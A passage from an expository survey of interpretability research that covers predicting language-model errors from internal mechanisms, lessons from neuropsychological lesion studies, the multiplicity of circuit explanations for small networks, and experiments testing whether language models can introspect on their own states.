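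Their more successful method is *counterfactual simulation*. In the name task, the internal variable records whether the answer is the first or the second name. Given a new sentence, the method copies the activations for this variable into runs on several ordinary sentences that the model has completed correctly. If the variable's value is "second", the model should now output the second name in each of them. The more often it does, the higher the estimated probability that the model's answer to the new sentence is correct. If unfamiliar names have disrupted the variable, copying it should produce the predicted names less often.

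*Value probing* takes less compute because it needs no swaps once researchers have located the variable. They train a linear probe on ordinary cases to read the variable's value, such as "first" or "second", from the activations. If the probe gives "second" a probability of 0.98 on a new sentence, they predict that the model will answer correctly. If it gives the two values similar probabilities, they predict an error.

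The comparison methods included *confidence scores*, which use only the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of its answer, and ordinary probes trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using activations at the last token of the prompt. Huang and colleagues measured success by *AUC-ROC*, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The table shows seven of the ten changed conditions, with the best of four kinds of confidence score in each.

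| Task and change | Confidence score | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names: Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| PriceTag: another currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| RAVEL: another language | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| RAVEL: different examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| MMLU: a distracting option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| UnlearnHP: longer passages | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
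| UnlearnHP: reworded request | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Huang and colleagues report that counterfactual simulation improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier baselines, but they don't say whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. The best baseline on average, a confidence score, reached 0.723 across the ten conditions. A gain of 13.84 points would raise that to about 0.86, while a relative gain of 13.84% would raise it to about 0.82. The scores in individual conditions fit 0.86, so the gain is probably in points. Measured against the best baseline in each condition, it would be only about 6 points, but nobody would know in advance which baseline that was.

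Using the same kind of probe in two places is a fairer test of what the mechanism contributes. In the six conditions for names, PriceTag and RAVEL, moving the probe from the last token to the location of the internal variable raised the average from about 0.70 to 0.81. In MMLU and UnlearnHP, the variable was already at the last token, so knowing its location gave the probe no advantage.

MMLU and UnlearnHP are also the tasks that limit the general claim. On MMLU, researchers know only how the model selects one of the listed options, not how it works out the answer to a question about algebra or law. Under ordinary conditions, a confidence score predicted errors on MMLU slightly better than counterfactual simulation did (0.81 against 0.79). On UnlearnHP with longer passages, a confidence score was clearly better. The gains were most dependable where researchers knew the steps from question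 to answer.

Even a well-located variable may not help predict a model's errors. Huang and colleagues found variables in early layers that had a high IIA but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computed them correctly whether or not it went wrong later. They also did not compare their methods with asking the model several reworded versions of each question and checking whether its answers agree. That check would use only outputs and take about as much compute as counterfactual simulation.

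This is still the best evidence that knowing part of a mechanism can improve predictions, but other internal evidence can help too. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to judge whether brackets were balanced, using examples that fitted more than one rule. They could predict how the models would handle new cases just by observing attention patterns. *Inside-Out* proposes using the circuits inside image-recognition models to choose the model that will do best on new data.

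Researchers have identified few mechanisms for harder problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad mathematics problem will also solve variations of it. In preliminary tests, a probe was right 58% of the time and a method based on the model's confidence while reasoning was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither method used a proposed algorithm for solving the problems.

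### Lesions and double dissociations

Neuropsychologists learn about the healthy mind from people with brain damage, or *lesions*. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from a patient known as H.M. to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards, H.M. could repeat a short list of digits about as well as other people, but he could form almost no lasting memories of new events. In the late 1960s Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice studied a patient with the opposite problem, K.F., who could reliably repeat only one or two spoken digits but learned lists of words normally with practice.

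When damage impairs one task and spares another, neuropsychologists call the result a *dissociation*. By itself, H.M.'s dissociation doesn't show that the two tasks use separate mechanisms. Suppose both draw on a single resource of 100 units, and forming lasting memories needs 60 while repeating digits needs 30. An injury that leaves 50 units would then impair only the forming of lasting memories.

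But no loss of this resource could produce K.F.'s pattern, because any injury severe enough to stop him from repeating digits would also prevent him from forming lasting memories. Two patients with opposite patterns form a *double dissociation*, which rules out the explanation that one task is just harder. Many neuropsychologists have gone further and inferred that the two tasks depend on separate mechanisms, here a short-term and a long-term memory store.

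That further inference can fail even for the shifting calculator, which handles the second number one binary digit at a time. Three is 11 in binary and four is 100. If a fault makes the calculator lose the digit worth 1, it gets 412 × 3 wrong and 412 × 4 right. If it loses the digit worth 4, it gets 412 × 3 right and 412 × 4 wrong. This is a perfect double dissociation, but the calculator has no separate mechanisms for multiplying by three and by four. It uses the same procedure for both, with separable parts that handle different digits.

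David Plaut's 1995 paper *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* demonstrated the same problem in a neural network. Some patients with brain damage read concrete words such as "chair" better than abstract ones such as "truth", while at least one showed the opposite pattern. This could suggest that the brain handles the two kinds of word separately. Plaut used a network he and Shallice had built to map a word's letters to its meaning. A further set of connections then corrects slight errors in the meaning. Every word uses all of these connections.

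Damage to the connections from letters to meaning impaired abstract words more than concrete ones, while severe damage to the clean-up connections did the reverse. This happened because concrete words had many more features of meaning in this network, so the clean-up connections could restore them from partial information. The network had come to depend on clean-up for concrete words, but it had no part reserved for either kind of word.

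Plaut also compared many random lesions of the same size in the same place. Their effects varied considerably, which makes it risky to draw conclusions from individual patients, especially if researchers mainly publish the most striking cases. Researchers can make any number of lesions in identical copies of a language model, whereas neuropsychologists have to assume that their patients' brains were organised in the same way before the injury.

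A double dissociation is still evidence, because it is more probable if two tasks depend on separate mechanisms than if they draw on a single pool of resources. But before inferring separate mechanisms, an investigator also has to consider systems in which the tasks share parts and depend on them to different degrees.

### How interventions mislead

Redundancy can make an important component look useless. Taken alone, the 5% drop after removing GPT-2 small's name movers would suggest that they hardly matter. Removing other components along with the first can reveal which ones substitute for it, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Even the 26 heads in the circuit have about 67 million possible subsets.

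Brains can also compensate for damage, though often much more slowly than the backup heads, which take over within the same forward pass, with no change to the weights. In 2022, Elissa Newport and colleagues reported on teenagers and young adults who had a stroke in the left side of the brain around the time of birth. They understood language about as well as their healthy siblings, and processed it in the matching areas on the right. Similar damage in adults often causes lasting language problems. A researcher who studied only the people injured at birth might conclude that the left side is not involved in language.

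An intervention can also create a state that the system never normally enters, so its effect may reveal little about ordinary processing. Replacing a head's output with its average output reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. If a head outputs 1 for one name and −1 for another, its average output is 0, a value it never produces.

Even swapping values between two real inputs can create an abnormal state. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described how in 2023, with a toy network like this one:

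| | a | b | c | Output (2b + c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1 after the swap | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The network copies its input to *a* and *c*, while *b* is always 0. *a* has no effect on the output, so only *c* carries the input there. Suppose an investigator swaps the sum *a* + *b* and leaves the difference *a* − *b* alone, as one might after a distributed alignment search. The sum changes from 1 to 5 and the difference stays at 1, so *a* becomes 3 and *b* becomes 2. The output changes to 5 because the swap activates a route through *b* that the network otherwise never uses. She hasn't touched *c*, but she gets the same result as if she had found where the network stores its input.

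Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small's name task and in experiments on how models recall facts. An investigator can guard against it by checking whether the altered activations fall within the range that real inputs produce. In the toy network, a value of 2 for *b* would fail this check. In a related puzzle reported by Quanta Magazine, researchers can sometimes change a model's knowledge of a concept by editing one part of the model, despite strong evidence that it stores the concept in another. A successful edit therefore doesn't establish where the model stores the information.

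Silencing a brain area can also disrupt a behavior that doesn't require that area. In 2015 Timothy Otchy and colleagues temporarily silenced an area called Nif in songbirds, and the birds' songs deteriorated badly. When the researchers permanently destroyed Nif instead, the songs recovered within days, which showed that the birds don't need it to sing. The sudden loss of input from Nif had disrupted another area that controls song, and that area worked normally again once its activity had readjusted. Similarly, rats' learned movements suffered when the researchers silenced the motor cortex but recovered after permanent damage to it.

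## When several internal explanations pass the same tests

An investigator who avoids these errors may still find that more than one explanation fits. Moore's theorems concern boxes that nobody can open, but researchers can inspect every value in a small neural network and try every possible circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* to find out whether the usual tests rule out all but one explanation.

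### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Their main example is a network that computes XOR ("exclusive or"). It takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each between the inputs and the output. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both". An explanation has to specify which steps the network uses and which neurons carry them out.

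Researchers look for such explanations in two ways. Some find a circuit first and then work out what its parts do, as Wang and colleagues did for GPT-2 small's name task. Others start with an algorithm and look for its variables in the network, as in the price task. Méloux and colleagues tried both approaches on the same network. For the second, they used interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps that produce the output the algorithm predicts.

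| What they counted | What it had to do | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | compute XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed | 85 |
| Readings of a circuit | give every neuron a logical role that fits its activations | 535.8 per circuit on average |
| Mappings of two candidate algorithms onto neurons | reach an IIA of 100% | 159 |

The circuits and their readings account for 45,543 explanations, and the mappings for another 159. Both candidate algorithms had perfect mappings. The researchers counted only minimal mappings, to avoid counting variants of the same mapping separately. There may be many more explanations, because the researchers tried only two algorithms in this network and did not consider readings in which several neurons share one logical role.

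A circuit can have many readings because activations vary continuously, while a logical variable is either true or false. The investigator has to choose a cut-off for each neuron. Here is an even smaller, invented network for XOR, in which an output above 0.5 counts as 1:

| Inputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output (2 × neuron 1 − neuron 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one of them 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
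| both 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

If the cut-off is 0.5 for neuron 1 and 2 for neuron 2, neuron 1 means "A or B", neuron 2 means "both", and the output is "neuron 1 but not neuron 2". If the cut-offs are 1.5 and 0.5, neuron 1 means "both", neuron 2 means "A or B", and the output is "neuron 2 but not neuron 1". Both readings fit every row. Méloux and colleagues found a similar case in a trained network, where two first-layer neurons could stand for "not both" and "neither", or the other way round, depending on the cut-offs.

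### How different the explanations are

The totals overstate how much the readings differ. The researchers list all 24 readings of one circuit in that trained network, but these use only six different sets of cut-offs. The four readings that share a set of cut-offs differ only in how some neuron would respond to a combination of values that no input produces. For example, "neither" can't be true when "not both" is false, so on ordinary inputs it makes no difference how a later neuron would respond to that combination.

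The researchers also tested 56 logical formulas for XOR on this network, and four mapped onto it perfectly. Two of the four are "A or B, and not both" and "not (both or neither)". They map onto the same neurons with true and false swapped, so they are one mechanism under two sets of labels. A mechanism can still count as identifiable when its explanations differ only in this way.

Other differences between explanations are real. The two readings of the invented network assign different jobs to the same neuron, and two circuits that share few connections would lead an engineer to different parts of the network. Even if nine-tenths of the 45,702 explanations were duplicates of others, more than 4,500 distinct ones would remain.

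### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues found that the problem grew with network size when they trained networks with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. The median number of readings rose from 38 in the smallest networks to 910,000 in the largest, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. None of the networks had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect mapping. The counts of readings are underestimates because the researchers had to leave out the circuits with the most connections.

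Training networks to compute more functions had the opposite effect. In networks with three neurons per layer, the number of explanations fell as the number of logical functions they learned at once rose from one to four, then showed no clear change. The researchers had expected a network that computes more functions to use its neurons more efficiently, leaving less redundancy. A language model has far more neurons and far more to learn than these networks, so nobody can predict from the two trends how many explanations it would have.

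In their largest test, the researchers trained a network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They could not search the whole network, but they found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers, which had three neurons each. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these. The researchers accept that the problem might not arise in transformers trained on text, since their own networks are much simpler, but they say that anyone who believes this should show why the problem would disappear.

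### Matching any algorithm to any network

The mappings in these experiments assign each variable to its own group of neurons. Distributed alignment search can also swap a combination of activations, such as the sum of two. It uses an *alignment map*, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into the same number of new quantities. The investigator swaps some of these quantities and then converts the result back into activations. The map is usually linear, so each new quantity is a weighted sum of activations.

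That choice relies on the *linear encoding assumption*, also known as the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store information in this form. The definition of causal abstraction does not require it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what follows if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, under five conditions:

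1. One could number all the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as one could with all finite texts.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer for every input.

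The price task illustrates the proof. Its one variable, P, is true if the price is above the lower limit. Suppose "$3, between $5 and $10?" is question 17 and "$9, between $2 and $6?" is question 42. By the second condition, a layer's activations identify the question, so a map can convert them into two quantities that each identify the question. Question 17 becomes (17, 17) and question 42 becomes (42, 42). The first quantity can serve as P, because a question's number determines whether P is true.

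Swapping P from question 42 into question 17 gives (42, 17). No question produces this pair by itself, so the map can convert it into any activations that are not already in use. The algorithm predicts "yes" after this swap, and the third condition guarantees that some activations make the network answer "yes", so the map converts (42, 17) into one set of these. It does the same for every other mixed pair, with whatever answer the algorithm predicts. The unused activations never run out, because a continuous range contains uncountably many points.

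The map therefore stores the algorithm's answer to every possible swap, much as Block's machine stored a reply to every conversation. The network only converts the chosen activations into an answer. Anderson's proof about pictures and propositions also depends on an unrestricted translation between two kinds of state.

The proof treats activations as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. It also shows only that a suitable map exists, and finding one can be difficult. On a vector-matching task, Sutter and colleagues tried an algorithm that just copies the first input and does everything else in one step. When they trained their map on over a million examples, its IIA on those examples never exceeded 55%. It exceeded 99% when they trained and measured it on only 1,000 examples, which suggests that the map was too small to memorise the full set.

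### Language models with random weights

Sutter and colleagues also tested the name task on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned, and it outputs the other person's name. Their map was a reversible neural network with several layers.

Models with random weights reached an IIA of 100% at every size, even though they can't do the name task and so don't meet the theorem's fifth condition. A perfect score from a map this flexible is therefore no evidence that the algorithm explains how a model does the task.

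The researchers then followed the largest model through training. It began to master the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map had a nearly perfect IIA at every stage they tested, including before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and a linear map came close only in the fully trained model, roughly in line with the model's accuracy. So we learn almost nothing about the model from the most flexible map's score, but the simplest map that works depends on what the model has learned.

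### Ways to narrow the choice

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues tried this on small networks they had trained to use a known algorithm. The task has three inputs, *a*, *b* and *c*, each true or false. The answer is "(*a* and *b*) or (*b* and *c*)", which always equals "*b* and (*a* or *c*)". They trained one network to compute "*a* and *b*" and "*b* and *c*" as intermediate steps, and another to compute *b* and "*a* or *c*".

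| Network trained to work out | IIA of the right algorithm, linear map | IIA of the wrong algorithm, linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| "*a* and *b*", "*b* and *c*" | about 100% | about 75% | nearly 100% for both |
| *b*, "*a* or *c*" | about 100% | about 65% | about 100% for both |

The linear figures are for the second layer onwards. Linear maps identified the right algorithm both times, while non-linear maps did not distinguish between the two. But training had forced each network to keep the variables in separate neurons, where a linear map can easily find them, so the experiment shows that linear maps work when the linear encoding assumption is true.

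Networks do not always encode variables linearly. In 2024 Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat their input. The networks stored tokens from different positions at different orders of magnitude, and no linear map can separate them. Even if the encoding were always linear, that would not guarantee a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect mappings even when they assigned each variable to its own neurons, which is stricter than allowing any linear map.

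Testing a map on unfamiliar inputs removes some false matches. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but contained names from the map's training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, they could no longer match the algorithm to the model with random weights, evidently because that map had depended on particular names. In the trained model, the non-linear map still had a perfect IIA and the linear map a fairly high one.

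Testing on new inputs is worth doing routinely, but it doesn't rule out every wrong explanation. In the experiment with *a*, *b* and *c*, the non-linear maps still matched the wrong algorithm when the researchers measured IIA on new inputs. The maps had probably learned to compute the wrong algorithm's variables themselves, using information in the activations. XOR leaves almost no new inputs to test, because its two inputs have only four combinations.

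Simplicity also can't always single out one explanation. It didn't in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, and they doubt that anyone should reject a completely different explanation because it involves one more neuron. Networks don't always use the most economical method available either, as Li and colleagues found with shuffled objects. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complicated alignment map. Researchers can at least compare a map's scores on a trained model and a random one. An eight-layer map scores about the same on both, so the likelihood ratio for its score is close to 1, but a high score for a linear map is much more probable if the model has learned the task.

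Combining different kinds of test can rule out more explanations. In the invented XOR network, both readings fit the activations on ordinary inputs, but swapping in an activation from another input distinguishes them. Suppose an investigator runs the network with one input at 1 and replaces neuron 1's value with the value it takes when both inputs are 1. The output becomes 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, which still counts as 1. The first reading predicts this, because "A or B" is still true and neuron 2 still signals "not both". On the second reading, neuron 1 now signals "both", so the output should be 0. Of the nine possible combinations of values for the two neurons, the first reading predicts the output correctly in all nine and the second in only three.

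In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. They look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. On this view, researchers can identify a set of explanations that no available test can separate, and a new kind of test may divide the set further. The 45,543 readings of the XOR network had to fit its activations but not pass a swap test, so swaps would probably eliminate many of them. The 159 mappings had already passed a swap test. Méloux and colleagues counted the explanations that pass each test separately, so their counts don't show how many would pass all the tests.

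Some researchers would accept several explanations if each helps them predict and control the network. Physicists likewise accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe a system in different terms but predict the same motion. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues took this position in 2024, in reply to Makelov's finding that a swap can activate a route the network normally never uses. They argued that explanations from distributed alignment search are still useful for predicting and changing what a model does.

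This is reasonable if the explanations agree about everything the user will want to do. But the map for the random Pythia model also predicted every swap correctly until the names changed. Rival circuits also matter to someone who wants to remove an ability from a network, because disabling one may leave another intact.

Joshi and colleagues therefore want researchers to state which claim their evidence supports. If changing the activations in one layer makes a model refuse harmful requests more often, that supports a claim about the effect of the change on the prompts tested. It doesn't show that the layer contains *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the change will work against new jailbreaks.

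### The encoding as a claim of its own

A swap experiment with a linear map tests two claims together: that the network uses a certain algorithm, and that it stores the algorithm's variables linearly. If the swaps fail, either claim could be wrong. Sutter and colleagues ran into this problem with a network that receives four vectors and has to say whether "the first two match" and "the last two match" are both true or both false. With a linear map, the IIA for these two variables was much lower in the third layer than in earlier layers. The network may have combined them into an answer by then, or it may have kept them in a form that the linear map misses. A non-linear map had a nearly perfect IIA in the third layer, but such maps also scored above 80% on a network with random weights, so this result does not show which explanation is right.

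The transformer architecture gives some independent support for linear encoding, because attention and MLP components both begin by taking weighted sums of the vector they receive and so can use linearly stored information directly. However, an MLP can also extract information stored in other forms. The linear map's score rose with the Pythia model's accuracy, which Sutter and colleagues are inclined to count in favour of linear encoding, but they say they cannot justify this intuition formally.

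The evidence also has to be about the particular variable in question. A general finding that networks often store information linearly would not have been enough to predict that linear probes decode Othello-GPT's board far better as "mine" and "theirs" than as "black" and "white".

An investigator can include this uncertainty in the calculation. Suppose she thinks it 70% likely that a network would store a certain variable linearly if it used the algorithm she has in mind. If it does both, a linear map has a 5% chance of a low IIA. If the network uses the algorithm but stores the variable in another form, the chance is 90%, and it is also 90% if the network uses a different algorithm. The overall probability of a low IIA if she is right about the algorithm is

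0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.305

A low score then counts against the algorithm by 0.9 to 0.305, or about 3 to 1. If she had assumed linear encoding, she would have counted the same score as 18 to 1 against it. The difference comes entirely from the 70%, which is a claim about the network's internals and needs evidence from outside this experiment.

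## What people and models report about their own workings

Asking a system how it works is much easier than patching its activations. Suppose each of the three calculators had a key marked HOW that displayed "repeated addition". If the manufacturer had wired the same message into all three, the message would give a likelihood ratio of 1 between the designs. If the key instead displayed the last few totals from the register, those totals would be good evidence, because different procedures leave different totals.

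A system's report about its own workings is one of its outputs, and it is evidence about the mechanism only if the reported state helps to cause the report. Even an accurate report can fail to meet this condition. A language model that says it is a transformer is right, but it may only be repeating what it learned in training. Training text also contains many descriptions of people's thoughts, which a model can imitate whatever is happening inside it.

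Researchers can test a system's report about its internal state by changing that state and checking whether the report changes with it. They can also compare the report with the guess of an observer who has the same data. If the guess is just as accurate, the report gives no reason to think the system has *privileged access*, a way of learning about itself that others lack.

### Reasons people give for their choices

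In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

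In another study, students memorised word pairs. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight word pairs, the share of expected answers rose from 10% to 20%. When explaining their answers, the students seldom mentioned the word pairs and said, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it.

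Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own behaviour with the same common-sense theories an outsider would use. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking students to rate a job applicant from her file. They varied details in the file, such as whether she had spilled coffee during an interview, to measure how much these affected the ratings. The students were mostly wrong about which details had influenced them, except when they rated intelligence. Their accounts closely matched the guesses of people who had not read the file.

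These results show less than Nisbett and Wilson concluded. The effect of the spilled coffee is a difference between groups, but each student read only one version of the file, so she couldn't compare her rating with the one she would have given after reading the other. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller raised this kind of objection in 1978. The shoppers' answers may also have been true but incomplete. If a shopper examines the stockings from left to right and the last pair feels softest, she can correctly say that she chose it for its softness without knowing that the order made it feel soft. Agreement between people's explanations and those of outsiders also doesn't prove that people lack access to their own mental processes. A driver can correctly say she braked because the light was red, even though any passenger would give the same reason.

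Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues avoided some of these objections in a 2005 experiment. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three of the trials, he used sleight of hand to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed no more than 26% of these swaps. In the other cases, they explained a choice they had not made, about as confidently and in as much detail as they explained their real choices. Some cited features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had, so those features cannot have been their reasons for choosing the other face.

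This effect, called *choice blindness*, shows that people can give a sincere explanation that describes a mental state they were not in. It doesn't show that they had no access to their reasons when they chose. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment, but for some choices an interviewer helped participants recall in detail how they had decided. Participants detected 80% of the swaps for those choices. But recalling a choice in detail also strengthens the memory of the chosen face, so it is unclear whether these participants had found their real reasons.

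Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that the reliability of a report depends on what people report and when. Someone who multiplies 17 by 6 in her head can say "60, 42, 102" as she goes, because she is attending to those numbers. An experimenter can check them against her pauses and mistakes. If he asks her a week later why she used that method, she may have to guess. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, cite later work by Ericsson and Simon for the similar conclusion that people can genuinely introspect, but largely only on slow, step-by-step thinking.

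### Models that predict themselves

Felix Binder and colleagues used the observer test on language models in *Looking Inward* (2024). They fine-tuned a model to answer questions about its own behaviour, such as whether the second letter of its reply to a given prompt would be a vowel. They also trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. If the first model's self-knowledge came only from those examples, the second model should have predicted the first model's behaviour equally well. But Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8% of the time. The method worked for simple properties of short answers and failed on more complex tasks.

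A model could make such predictions by starting to work out its reply and reading off the second letter. It could then predict its own replies better than other models can, even if it had no information about how it produces them.

Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald looked for privileged access in 21 open-weight models in 2025. Language models usually assign a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one that differs by a word or two. The researchers asked each model directly about such sentences and compared its answers with the probabilities it assigned to them. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey writes that Song and colleagues explain results like Binder's by similarity,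 because models predict similar models better and each model is most similar to itself.

With Harvey Lederman, the same researchers then proposed a stricter definition, under which a model introspects only if it learns about itself more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. They were responding to a suggestion that a model shows a minimal form of introspection when it works out from its own text that its *temperature* (the setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens) is high. Another model can draw the same conclusion from the same text.

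### Injecting a concept

Lindsey's experiments test whether a model's report changes with its internal state. To obtain a vector for a concept such as "bread", he recorded a Claude model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He told the model that he might inject a thought into its activations, added the vector at one layer, and asked whether the model detected a thought and what it was about. The model received the same text with or without an injection, so nobody could tell from the prompt alone whether there had been one.

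Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 were best at detecting injected concepts. With injection at the best strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. To succeed, it had to name the concept correctly and report an injected thought before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

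A "yes" from this model is therefore much more informative than a "no". Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so a "yes" is at least six or seven times as probable with an injection as without one. But if all the failures were denials, the model would say "no" to 80% of injections, so a "no" would hardly change the odds that there was one.

Lindsey checked several simpler explanations:

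- The vectors might make the model say yes to anything. He injected them while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and it did not say yes more often.
- The model might want an excuse to talk about the concept. He told it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and it still reported an injection in 18% of 50 trials.
- The model might respond to any disturbance. Random vectors had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then the model reported only 9 of 100.

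Detecting an injection and naming the concept also seem to be separate abilities, because the words the model gave for random vectors had no discernible pattern. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar prompt and grades the two abilities separately.

The success rate depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", an injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 responses suggested any awareness of the concept. In December 2025, Ely Hahami and colleagues reported that Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model than Opus 4.1, also named the concept 20% of the time under Lindsey's procedure. But its performance collapsed when they changed the question or offered a list of concepts to choose from. The model was better at judging an injection's strength, choosing the correct level out of four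 up to 70% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually called it an accident. If he had injected the concept of bread into the activations before that reply, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own, and it invented a reason for having said it. These explanations resembled those people give in choice blindness experiments. Injecting the concept after the reply did not have this effect. The model's claim that it meant to say the word therefore depended on an earlier internal state.

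These experiments are good evidence that some reports depend on the state they describe, but weaker evidence that models monitor their ordinary processing. A network might detect that its activations are unusual and then name whichever concept is most active, without monitoring its processing at other times. Lindsey does not claim to have identified the mechanism, and warns that it may be shallow and narrowly specialised.

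### States that a model can put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried to identify the internal states that a model is able to report. They measured how a small change to the activations at one layer affects the tokens that the model produces, at that point or later in the text. They averaged this effect over 1,000 passages to remove anything peculiar to one of them. Leaving out some rescaling, their *Jacobian lens* computes

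token scores = W × J × h

Here *h* is the layer's activation vector, *J* is the average effect of a change in *h* on the network's final vector, and *W* contains the weights that turn the final vector into token scores. The lens gives each token its own direction in the layer. The *J-space* consists of the vectors built from a small number of these directions. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in activations at any layer.

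When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model said it. When they replaced the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model said "Rugby". They point out that we should expect some such effect, because they selected these directions for their influence on output.

They then split vectors like Lindsey's into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The inside part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping the inside part put the new item among the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder at the same strength. This comparison also favours the J-space partly by construction.

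The same directions also affect reasoning, which is more surprising. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. Swapping the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the expected new answer for 70% of 50 prompts. Swapping the intermediate concept worked in earlier layers than swapping the answer did, which is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction contained some of the answer "8".

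Other swaps changed what the model said about a text but not how it continued the text. In the examples below, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", or numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties.

| Task | Response before the swap | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of a passage | Spanish | French |
| Give the word for "hello" in that language | Hola | Bonjour |
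| Continue the passage | in Spanish | in Spanish |
| Say how many characters a line has | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | F | S |
| Continue the text with lines of the same length | correct line breaks | same line breaks |

The same pattern appeared across eight passages for language and eleven for line length. After the swap, the model would label a passage French but continue it in Spanish. Its report depended on one internal state, while a different state controlled its writing. A report can therefore change with an internal state and still be a poor guide to the mechanism behind the behaviour. Asking can also create the state that the model reports. The lens showed almost no numbers while the model was continuing the text, but numbers appeared when a question required the count. Dehaene and Naccache see a similar gap between a model's account of how it adds and how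 it actually adds.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the J-space as a *global workspace*. In global workspace theory, which Dehaene and Naccache helped develop, specialised brain processes work mostly without awareness, and information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of them at once. The experiments support a functional comparison, since several kinds of processing in the model use the same directions. The researchers do not claim that the model has the full architecture of the theory, and take no position on whether it has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark, but note that the brain sustains its workspace through feedback loops, which a transformer's forward pass lacks.

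Suppressing the most active J-space directions made the model use more mechanical terms to describe its own processing, and also to describe an imagined person waiting by the phone for bad news. The J-space therefore seems to support writing about experience in general, and the result gives no reason to believe what the model says about its own experience.

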